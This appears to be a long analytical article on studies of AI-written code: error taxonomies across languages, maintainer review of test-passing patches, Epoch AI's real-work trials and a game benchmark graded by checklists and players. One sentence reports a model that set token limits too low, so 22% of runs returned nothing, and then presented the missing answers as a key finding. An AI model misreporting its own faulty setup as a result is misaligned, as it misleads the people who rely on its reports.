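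The final lists have 15 categories for compilation errors and 16 for crashes. GPT-4.1-mini assigned the labels from the code, the error message and, for crashes, the test results. It was also one of the seven models under study, but this probably made little difference because it had the error message to work from. On the 600 programs that experts had labelled by hand, its labels exactly matched theirs for 84% to 91% of compilation errors and 81% to 91% of crashes, depending on the language. Each figure is based on only 75 programs, so the true rate behind the 84%, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 91%.

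When a crash produced only a vague message, GPT-4.1-mini tended to label it "out of bounds". In C++ it found 97% of the real out-of-bounds errors, but only 78% of the programs it gave that label had one. Nogueira and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each category's count by its precision (here 78%) and dividing by its recall (here 97%). For the plain prompt, this lowers the C++ out-of-bounds count from 970 to about 780, or from 60% of the crashes to 48%. Out of bounds is still the largest category, and the researchers report that the correction changed none of their overall trends.

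### The same mistakes in four languages

With the plain prompt, the most common compilation errors were:

| Compilation error | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 56.6% | 8.1% | 35.5% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| Missing public class | 0% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |
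| Ownership and lifetime | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Number of errors | 6,706 | 3,611 | 6,850 | 12,942 |

C and C++ programs must import almost everything, even the code for printing text, while Java and Rust load the basics automatically. That probably explains most of the difference in missing imports.

The number of errors matters as well as the share. In the row for incompatible types, Java's share is twice that of C++, but the counts are similar (1,551 and 1,358) because Java has fewer errors of other kinds. Rust's share is almost the same as Java's but represents 5,616 errors, so the models had more trouble with types in Rust.

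Crashes vary by language too:

| Crash | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Number too large | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Wrong handling of input | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Out of memory | 10.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Endless or too deep recursion | 8.0% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Number of crashes | 1,616 | 4,051 | 2,955 | 5,700 |

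Rust had 2,508 crashes from numbers that were too large, and C++ had 62. These counts depend on how each language handles such numbers, so they don't show that the models were 40 times worse at arithmetic in Rust. In Java, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary integer can hold, gives −2,147,483,648, and the program carries on. Rust, in the debug mode that the researchers describe, stops with an error. The same mistake therefore causes a crash in one language and a wrong answer in another, and this study counts only the crash.

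The usual C and C++ input functions skip spaces and blank lines, so a program that misreads the format often continues with wrong data. Java and Rust are stricter, so the same mistake crashes the program.

### How the mix changes with difficulty

Missing imports made up 38.9% of compilation errors on the easiest problems and 25.7% on the hardest. The share from undeclared variables rose from 4.4% to 9.1% by the third of the four difficulty levels. Among crashes, the share from out-of-bounds errors rose from 36.1% to 48.3%, while the share from errors in handling input fell from 25.8% to 10.9%. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that harder problems need longer programs, with more variables and functions to keep consistent.

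This seems plausible, but the models may not have forgotten imports less often on harder problems. The share of missing imports would also fall if other errors increased, as with GPT-4's incomplete output in the Snake study. The raw counts aren't enough to tell either. The hardest level had 2,775 compilation errors and the level below it had 8,508, probably because the hardest level has fewer problems.

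### Shares and counts by model

Differences between models are easier to interpret, because every model attempted the same problems the same number of times. These are the C++ compilation errors with the plain prompt:

| Model | All errors | Missing imports | Share | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 1,331 | 53.5% | 1,155 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1,211 | 620 | 51.2% | 591 |
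| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1,019 | 571 | 56.0% | 448 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 970 | 542 | 55.9% | 428 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 532 | 93.2% | 39 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 198 | 57.1% | 149 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 102 | 1 | 1.0% | 101 |

Missing imports make up a larger share of errors for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for any other model, but it forgot fewer imports than four of the other models did and made the fewest errors of other kinds. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 14B have nearly the same share of each error type, but the coding model made well under half as many errors. Training on code seems to have reduced the number of mistakes without changing the mix of types.

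Each model wrote 8,255 C++ programs with this prompt, so GPT-oss-120b made at most one compilation error per 80 programs. This model, the newest of the seven, forgot only one import in all its C++ programs, which is hard to reconcile with Nogueira and colleagues' conclusion that all the models frequently make trivial mistakes such as missing imports. All seven models are well behind today's best, and Qwen2.5 14B alone made 37% of the C++ errors, so the overall figures are best read as describing small and older models.

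Wang and colleagues' pool of 557 wrong solutions has the same weakness, because four models that solved about a third of HumanEval or less produced 497 of them, while GPT-4 produced 18. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of generated configuration files, avoids this problem by sampling equally from every model, and warns that its taxonomy therefore shows the range of failures, not how common they are.

An error type can also make up a larger share of crashes because it happens more often. Recursion errors, in which a function calls itself too many times, made up 28.3% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's Java crashes and 7.9% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to larger models making fewer errors of other kinds, which also lets their programs run long enough to reach deep recursion. But Gemini also had more recursion errors, 118 against 72, so its smaller total number of crashes can't be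 the whole explanation. Larger models may choose recursive methods more often.

Percentages alone can hide changes in the number of errors. The chain-of-thought prompt cut missing imports in C++ from 56.6% of 6,706 compilation errors to 40.7% of 5,909. Missing imports fell by about 1,390, but all other errors together rose by about 590, or 20%. References to undeclared functions, for example, rose from 454 to about 740.

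### What feedback repaired

After a failure with the plain prompt, the model got up to two more tries with feedback from the tests. For compilation errors, the outcomes included:

| Original error | Error still there | Error gone, tests still fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing public class | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Ownership and lifetime | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
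| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |

Models usually removed the reported compiler error, but few of the repaired programs were correct. In the table, only about one in eight programs with a missing import went on to pass, which casts doubt on Nogueira and colleagues' suggestion that adding missing imports automatically could bring substantial improvements. Most of the others probably had further faults that were hidden until the code compiled. The model may also have introduced new mistakes when it rewrote the program. Adding the missing import to the original program and rerunning it, as BigCodeBench's calibrated score does, would separate the two explanations.

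Crashes were harder to repair. After feedback, between 62% and 75% of the programs in each category still crashed or no longer compiled, and only 4% to 10% passed every test. The "still there" figures for crashes and compilation errors aren't comparable, because any crash after feedback counts as a failed repair, while a compilation error counts as repaired once that particular error is gone.

### What the 86,726 errors leave out

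Nogueira and colleagues excluded programs that gave wrong answers or ran out of time. A compiler message or crash report shows fairly clearly what happened, but explaining a wrong answer requires working out what the program was meant to do, which is hard to do consistently for tens of thousands of programs.

The total is therefore not the number of failures and cannot be used to calculate a success rate. At most 19% of the first attempts crashed or failed to compile, and an unknown number of others compiled and ran without crashing but still failed. "Missing import" makes up 56.6% of the compilation errors in C++, but its share of all failed C++ programs must be smaller. The exclusion also affects some languages more than others, as the arithmetic errors show.

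Excluding wrong answers from a count of errors matters most for stronger models, whose code usually runs. In tests by Dou and colleagues in 2024, GPT-4 failed 24 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, and 22 of those programs ran normally but returned a wrong result. Excluding wrong answers would have left only two failures.

### How the task changes the mix

Sixteen models wrote 160,000 solutions for Cui's web-app benchmark, WebApp1K, and only 172 of them, about 0.1%, failed to compile. By contrast, up to 20% of the Rust programs in Nogueira and colleagues' study would not compile. The WebApp1K programs were short, typically about 40 lines of JavaScript, and the prompt included the tests they had to pass.

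Part of the gap comes from the language, though. JavaScript doesn't check in advance whether every function exists, so a call to a missing one fails only when the program reaches it. Cui has separate error types for modules that aren't installed and for functions called where they aren't available. A Java or Rust compiler would reject most programs with these errors before they ran. Nogueira and colleagues left out languages like JavaScript and Python for this reason.

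Cui also found that 93% of the error logs contained a single error or the same type of error twice, and concluded that a failed program is often one bug away from being correct. The logs may understate the number of bugs, because a test normally stops at its first failure and any later errors aren't logged. In the contest programs, fixing the reported error was rarely enough to make the program correct.

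Whole projects fail in different ways. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, asked 16 models to recreate 38 existing Python projects, each in a single pass without running any code. No model passed more than 45% of the functional tests on average. The researchers then reviewed 446 of the generated projects and their test logs, and gave each failure one main category. In 17.2% of cases the tests couldn't start, for example because a file was missing. In the other 82.8%, the tests started but the program did the wrong thing, crashed or hung.

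The boundary between these groups depends on when a fault shows up. One model's version of Celery, a tool for scheduling tasks, lacked a file that the tests needed in order to load, so it counted toward the 17.2%. Another model's version of Folium, a mapping library, crashed later, when the tests called a missing function, and Pan and colleagues classed this as a problem of runtime quality. Both models had left out part of the project. *RealBench* (2026), another benchmark of whole projects, instead lists unfinished modules and placeholder code among its failures.

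The prompt also affects how failures divide among error types. Pan and colleagues told every model which files and modules the tests would expect. When they left this out for one project, a library for hiding messages in images, GPT-5.2's score fell from 67% to 17%, mostly because the tests couldn't find the right parts of the program. If they had left it out for every project, far more than 17.2% of the failures might have come before the tests could start.

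## When maintainers review code that passed the tests

Hidden tests check what a program does. Maintainers, the developers who look after a software project and decide which patches to merge into its main code, also care how the code is written, because they will have to read and change it later. In a study from March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted about 40% of these patches. They also accepted only about two thirds of a set of human patches that the same projects had once merged, so the size of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted depends on how one adjusts for the maintainers' strictness.

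### How METR ran the reviews

The patches are solutions to tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI had already run many models on the benchmark, and METR used the patches from five of them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model worked in a harness and had one chance to submit.

METR recruited four maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the five models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on all 500.

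The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each problem. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, apparently 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed a random 47 of the 95 patches that people had written for the same tasks.

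The maintainers were not told where each patch came from, although they knew that people had written some of them. The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a patch that the project had merged, and AI-written code often has recognisable patterns. They reviewed the patches in waves, and no task appeared twice in a wave, because seeing earlier attempts at a problem might change how a reviewer judged later ones. The data show no sign of this effect, since the chance of acceptance rose by only 1.6 percentage points with each later wave, with a standard error of 3.7.

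Reviewers normally have help from continuous integration, software that runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. It couldn't run on such old versions, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. They also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the models to write proper ones.

### Patches that failed the tests

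The main analysis counts every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected and uses the maintainers' opinions only for the rest. This rule saved a lot of reviewing, but it assumes that the tests never fail a patch that a maintainer would have merged.

METR gives two reasons for thinking the tests rarely reject valid patches. Human annotators had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests, and when the maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that failed the tests, which covered 27 tasks, they found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for that rate gave similar results.

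The check is small, though, and the researchers did not choose the 31 patches at random. By the Wilson formula, one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The screening also missed many faults, since OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, while Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. If maintainers would have merged 18% of the failed patches, the overall merge rate would rise by about eight points, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

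### Why maintainers turned down working patches

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason:

- **Core functionality.** The patch doesn't correctly solve the problem, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code.** The patch touches unrelated parts of the project and damages them.
- **Code quality.** The patch is too long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

A rejection for either of the first two reasons means the tests gave a false pass. A patch rejected for code quality may still do everything the user asked for. The gap between tests and maintainers therefore comes from both errors in the tests and the maintainers' stricter standard of success.

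The types of failure changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more patches merged than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more broken core functionality among its test-passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was barely higher. Much of its progress was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that passed and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 tasks and improved mainly in code quality.

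GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, about as many as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse.

### What the human baseline does to the gap

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). METR treats this rate as the score good work gets from these reviewers and divides each model's merge rate by it. A model with a merge rate of 34% gets a scaled score of 34%/0.68 = 50%. All the human patches pass the tests, so dividing by their pass rate leaves the automated score unchanged.

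The published gap between the automated score and the merge rate is 34.9 points without scaling and 24.2 points with it. These two figures are enough to work out the averages behind them. If m is the unscaled merge rate, scaling raises it to m/0.68, and that increase must equal the difference between the gaps:

m/0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7

This gives m = 22.7%, and the other figures follow:

| Average of the five models | Unscaled | Scaled to human patches |
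|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Merged by maintainers | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap in points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

Maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or 42% after scaling. METR's summary, that roughly half would not be merged, falls between the two figures.

The unscaled figure estimates how often these reviewers would accept a patch. The scaled figure compares the models with people, but its baseline comes from a small sample. With 32 acceptances in 47, the 95% interval for the baseline runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap is large across that whole range, since dividing the unscaled figure by 54% would give about 15 points and dividing it by 80% would give about 29.

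The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because each model submitted once, while the human patches are final versions, many of which had probably improved in response to reviewers' comments. People's first drafts would presumably have done worse than 68%.

Maintainers thought some of the patches they rejected were nearly ready to merge. When the researchers counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unscaled gap fell by about a third, from 34.9 points to 23.8.

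### Whether the gap is growing

The scaled merge rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. METR considers this only weak evidence that models improve more slowly when maintainers judge their code. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and it depends on which models are in the sample. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five that was not state of the art at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

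The merge rate rose more slowly than the automated score for Sphinx and pytest, but faster for scikit-learn. The average gap between the two was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter maintainer.

Even a real difference in trend might not mean that code quality is falling behind. The unscaled difference is 15.5 points a year, and the same algebra as before gives yearly rises of about 28 points for the automated score and 18 for the scaled merge rate. If maintainers had merged the same share of every model's passing patches (58% after scaling), the merge rate would still have risen more slowly than the automated score, by about 16 points a year. The observed trend is therefore roughly what one would expect if the maintainers' view of passing patches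 hadn't changed.

### The same gap in minutes

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success rate against task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
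|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is six or seven times as long when tests judge its code as when maintainers do. The individual time horizons are rough estimates. Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, which makes the curve hard to fit, and the 50% point often lies outside the range of the data.

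The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, argues that such gaps close fast because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap would close in 8 to 17 months. This assumes that the time horizon measured by maintainers' standards doubles as quickly as the one measured by tests, which the data are too noisy to confirm.

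### What METR does not claim

The study doesn't show that the models can't write mergeable code. The models got no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with code quality and project conventions. The patches all came from a single harness.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old and well behind today's best, so the percentages are out of date. The reason for the gap probably still holds, because test suites can't detect unreadable code. If AI agents come to write and review most of a project's code, its maintainers may stop caring about some of the problems that led to these rejections.

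### An earlier comparison on larger tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already compared tests with review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The human patches for these tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, and had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

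Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a basic harness, passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then picked one attempt per task and reviewed 15 of them by hand, leaving out three for lack of time. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. In counts, the problems were:

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality wrong or missing | 11 | 1 |
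| Too few tests written | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

One task called for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several codes. The model's version did the same job as the human one, but it was longer, repeated checks that the project didn't need, and didn't use an existing function that counts characters correctly. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewer estimated that fixing the patch would take 15 minutes.

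METR's researchers estimated that making a patch mergeable would take 42 minutes of work on average. For patches that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. These are rough guesses, and the researchers don't maintain either project.

Zero out of four is consistent with the 2026 result, because a true merge rate of nearly 50% could produce it by chance. The requirements were also stricter, since a patch without tests failed. But relaxing that rule would not have made any of the four patches pass, because each had at least three of the five problems.

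The prompt explains some of the failures. It included an instruction to run the project's formatting checks but none to write documentation. Maintainers would expect documentation anyway, so the reviewers in effect graded the model on a requirement it had to infer from the rest of the project.

### From patches to programs written from one prompt

All these patches came from harnesses, so the merge rates don't measure how often a single completion succeeds. The results are one-shot only in that nobody sent the model a second message.

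The rejections for core functionality are the most relevant to new programs. A model can write a Snake game that passes every test but is broken in a way that nobody thought to test. The rejections for code quality are less relevant, since many were about the conventions of an established project. A 100-line game in a single file has no such conventions, and a beginner who only wants to play it will never read the code. Reviewers would probably reject more programs if someone intended to maintain them.

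Other studies could easily use a human baseline too. In the Snake study, Yang and colleagues could not tell how strict their grading was. They could have mixed ten or so working games by human programmers in with the models' games, without telling the grader, to see how often a good game failed. If the grader had rejected three of the ten, there would have been reason to doubt some of the models' failures too.

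Running the tests before the review would also save effort, because a script can throw out the games that crash and people need to play only the rest.

### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a human review of work that tests can't easily cover. In February, the researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from Ho's job and judged the results personally. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty settings. Claude Code's version worked and looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, which only someone who knew the economic model would have noticed. It also had no way to compare two scenarios.

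The larger version of this trial gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

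People graded the results against a rubric listing what Epoch AI would check in an employee's work. The score is the share of items met, and only 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, with averages of 65%. They warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may be meeting the easier items.

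In one case, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard of work that Epoch AI would accept from an employee. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2's index score of 174 was a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

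Partial credit again gives a very different impression from all-or-nothing scoring. In October, the two leading models met 65% of the rubric items, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result. The choice of tasks is part of the reason. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them pushes the number of fully completed tasks towards zero, however good the models become.

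The tasks also come from one employer, and most do not produce programs. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work such as choosing experiments, so these scores probably understate how well they write code.

### What review costs and how far reviewers disagree

Human review is slow and must be repeated for every new model. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and had them judge only half the human patches to save time. If each review took 15 minutes, the 343 reviews would have taken about 86 hours. Testing five new models on the same 95 tasks could require up to 475 more reviews, while the automated tests can simply run again. Hong and colleagues say that their hand grading takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

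The cost of maintainer review limits how many people can judge the same patch. In the maintainer study, the two scikit-learn reviewers split the patches between them at random, so their agreement can't be measured with Cohen's kappa. The next best evidence of reviewer agreement comes from the 47 human-written patches, all of which an earlier reviewer had accepted. The current reviewers rejected 15 of them.

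Not all of those 15 rejections were serious. The maintainers rated 40 of the human patches (about 85%) at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the average rating was 90%. If all 32 accepted patches were in that group, eight of the 15 rejected ones were too. Reviewers seem to disagree most about the last details before merging.

Why they disagreed affects which of the two gaps to believe. If the human patches are all good and each reviewer rejects a random 32% of good work, the unscaled merge rate is too low for the models as well, and dividing it by 0.68 is the right correction. Two such reviewers would agree on only about 56% of the patches (0.68² + 0.32²). If instead 32% of the human patches have real faults, perhaps because the projects' standards have risen since, every competent reviewer would reject the same patches, and the unscaled rate correctly measures how many AI patches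 are good enough.

Having a second maintainer review the 47 human patches would help distinguish between these explanations and would take perhaps 12 more hours. Collecting many opinions on each item, as *AAAWorld* does with players, is much harder with maintainers, because few people know a project well enough to judge its code.

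## Games built from a single prompt, graded by checks and by players

*AAAWorld*, a November 2026 benchmark, compares human ratings with automated checks on 979 games built by AI models. Sixty-three people gave the games 11,794 ratings, and a software agent graded the same games against a checklist. The two scores were only weakly related.

### One prompt, one game

Each task starts from a commercial game released between 2016 and 2025. The prompt is about 50 words long. It gives the game's name and subgenre, and requires the model to borrow only the core mechanics and create original characters, levels, art and code. The new game must use Three.js, a JavaScript library for 3D graphics in a browser.

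The models work in a harness, but it is unclear how much they test their games. The first prompt doesn't mention testing, and the standing instructions tell the model not to "score or evaluate the game". Some models may take that as a reason not to play their games, so an explicit instruction to test might raise the scores.

The main comparison uses 135 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 1,001. Each model built one game per task in a harness called OpenCode. Of the 979 games, 619 are first versions and 360 are later revisions.

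### A checklist and a rating

The automated grader is Codex running GPT-6 Astra, which opens each game in a browser and operates it. The game must first pass six gates: the page loads, the program starts, a drawing area appears, the picture isn't blank, play is reachable, and no error blocks it. A game that fails any gate scores zero. The others get points for 41 items in ten categories:

| Category | Points | Example of a check |
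|---|---|---|
| Startup | 15 | The main assets load |
| Rendering | 15 | The scene is visible |
| Entry | 10 | The start button works |
| Keyboard | 12 | Different keys have different effects |
| Mouse and touch | 8 | Clicks get a response |
| Basic play | 15 | Play continues for 10 to 30 seconds |
| Rule feedback | 10 | The score updates |
| Game loop | 8 | The game ends and restarts cleanly |
| Stability | 4 | The game survives ten rapid inputs |
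| Performance | 3 | The player can start within ten seconds |

The grader skips items that don't apply, such as touch controls in a keyboard game, and reports the share of the remaining points that the game earned. A game can earn 40 points just by opening, drawing a scene and letting the player start. No item covers whether the game looks good or is enjoyable.

The players came from a pool of over 1,000 volunteers, and each had to pass an interview with a trial session. Before rating a game, they read a description of the commercial original and watched a video of it, then played the new game without knowing which model had made it. They rated its quality as a percentage of the original's, in steps of five. A rating below 50 means the game is clearly worse than similar games, 50 to 74 means it is recognisable but has clear gaps, and 75 or more means it is close to the original. They also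 graded stability, playability, visual quality and feedback to the player's actions.

### Which model wins depends on the judge

These are the results for the two models that attempted every task:

| Tier | Tasks | Checklist: GPT-6 Astra | Checklist: Opus 5.5 | Players: GPT-6 Astra | Players: Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 81.95 | 86.75 | 46.61 | 40.94 |
| Medium | 40 | 77.16 | 80.63 | 48.21 | 38.99 |
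| Hard | 50 | 87.61 | 83.68 | 42.71 | 40.37 |
| Challenge | 15 | 87.95 | 89.33 | 41.85 | 46.71 |

On the Easy and Medium tasks, Opus 5.5 did best on the checklist, but players preferred Astra's games. Astra also graded the checklist, so any bias toward its own games was too small to put them ahead there.

Astra's lead in the player ratings is unlikely to be chance on Medium (p = 0.0003) but could be on Hard (p = 0.14). On Easy, the lead is 5.7 points with plain averages (p = 0.0065), but it shrank to 3.0 points (p = 0.14) when the researchers corrected for lenient and harsh raters and took each game's median rating.

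The players preferred Opus 5.5's game on 11 of the 15 Challenge tasks. Average ratings on these tasks also varied across five harnesses, from 32.0 to 41.9 for Astra and from 40.5 to 46.7 for Opus 5.5. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, later got 48.1 and 45.0 in OpenCode. No model reached an average of 50 on any set of tasks.

Over all 979 games, the average checklist score was 84.84 and the average player rating was 39.86. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the checklist covers basic functions while the ratings measure quality against that of a commercial game. The rank correlation between checklist scores and player ratings, which is 1 if both put the games in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.174. Among the 715 games that scored at least 80 on the checklist, it was 0.025. The checklist therefore helps to identify badly broken games,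 but it is almost no use for predicting which of the mostly working games people will like.

In a game based on *Need for Speed Unbound*, for example, the steering was reversed, so the left key turned the car right. The keys responded and had different effects, which is what the keyboard items cover, but a player would notice the fault as soon as they tried to steer.

Of the four qualities that the players graded, playability had the closest link to the overall rating. Each extra point for playability, on a 25-point scale, went with 1.74 more points overall, compared with 1.14 for visual quality, 0.74 for feedback and 0.66 for stability. People tend to grade everything about a game they like generously, which could produce such links by itself. To check for this, the researchers split each game's raters into two groups, took the four grades from one and the overall rating from the other,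 and found that playability still had the closest link.

### Why "Hard" isn't always hard

The Easy, Medium and Hard tiers are based on the checklist scores of a single model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which built each of the 1,001 games once. Astra scored higher on the checklist in the Hard tier (87.61) than in the Easy tier (81.95).

Luck probably explains part of this. If one of Gemini's builds crashed, the task looked hard even if a second attempt would have worked. Another model had no particular reason to crash on the same task. A low checklist score also shows that a build lacked basic functions, not that the game is difficult to make well.

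Players' ratings of Astra's games fell from 46.6 on Easy tasks to 42.7 on Hard ones, but big-budget (AAA) games inspired 27 of the 50 Hard tasks and only 6 of the 30 Easy ones. Players rated games based on AAA titles about 3.3 points lower than other games by the same model in the same tier. The larger share of AAA-inspired tasks would therefore lower the Hard average by about 1.1 points (0.34 × 3.3), roughly a quarter of the drop.

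The tiers also can't be compared by averaging all the models in each, because eight models attempted the Easy tasks, but only the four with the highest player ratings went on to Medium, and the best two to Hard.

### One rating and twelve

People disagree a lot about the quality of a game. The researchers measured this with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between games. For the average of about 12 ratings, it was 0.727. The Spearman–Brown formula connects this to the reliability of a single rating:

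r_k = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of one rating and r_k that of the average of k ratings. Solving for r₁ gives

r₁ = 0.727 / (12.05 − 11.05 × 0.727) = 0.18

Only about 18% of the variation in single ratings comes from the games. The rest comes from who played and how the session went. The same formula gives a reliability of 0.31 for two ratings per game, 0.53 for five, 0.80 for about 18, and 0.90 for about 41.

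A developer who asks one friend to rate two games out of 100 therefore learns very little about which is better. People would probably agree more often on the single pass/fail judgement in the Snake study, which is easier to make. Averaging over tasks also helps, since a model's average on the Easy tier combines around 360 ratings if all its games passed the gates.

Noise in the ratings can't explain their weak correlation with the checklist. Unreliable ratings lower the measured correlation, but the standard correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability, raises it only from 0.174 to 0.20. If the automated grader's scores also vary between runs, the true correlation would be somewhat higher still.

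### Seventy-three seconds of play

Half of the sessions lasted 73 seconds or less, and only a quarter were longer than 103 seconds. That is long enough to notice reversed steering or an ugly scene, but too short to find out whether the third level works, whether the game gets dull, or whether a strategy game involves strategy. The ratings are first impressions, and they could favour a model whose games are strongest in the opening scene.

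Longer sessions had only slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.16). This is weak reassurance that short sessions give reliable ratings, because people may play longer when they like a game, and the data can't show what they would have thought after half an hour. The checklist has the same limitation, since one item requires only 10 to 30 seconds of continuous play. A small group of players could test this by playing 50 of the games for 20 minutes each and checking whether the ranking of the models changes.

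Ratings against commercial games are also hard to interpret. A studio may spend years on a game, so 40% could be a good result for a browser scene built from a 50-word prompt. The same rating could mean something different for a small puzzle game than for a *Total War* game. This matters little when two models attempt the same task, because both are rated against the same original. It matters more for the correlation over all 979 games, which compares ratings against many different originals with scores from a checklist that is nearly the same for every game. Correlating the two scores within each task would remove this effect.

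Turning the ratings into a success rate also requires a cut-off. Most of these games would fail if they had to reach a rating of 50, but 97% would succeed if they only had to start, because 979 of the 1,010 attempts passed the gates.

### What the zeros do to the ranking

Games that fail a gate count as zero in both scores. Of the 31 failures, 25 were on the Easy tier, where the weaker models took part. The table shows the published averages for that tier and what they become without the zeros:

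| Model | Passed the gates, of 30 | Checklist | Players | Checklist, passing games only | Players, passing games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 82.0 | 46.6 | 82.0 | 46.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 86.8 | 40.9 | 86.8 | 40.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 73.6 | 37.5 | 73.6 | 37.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23 | 53.0 | 29.2 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 | 67.3 | 28.5 | 74.8 | 31.7 |
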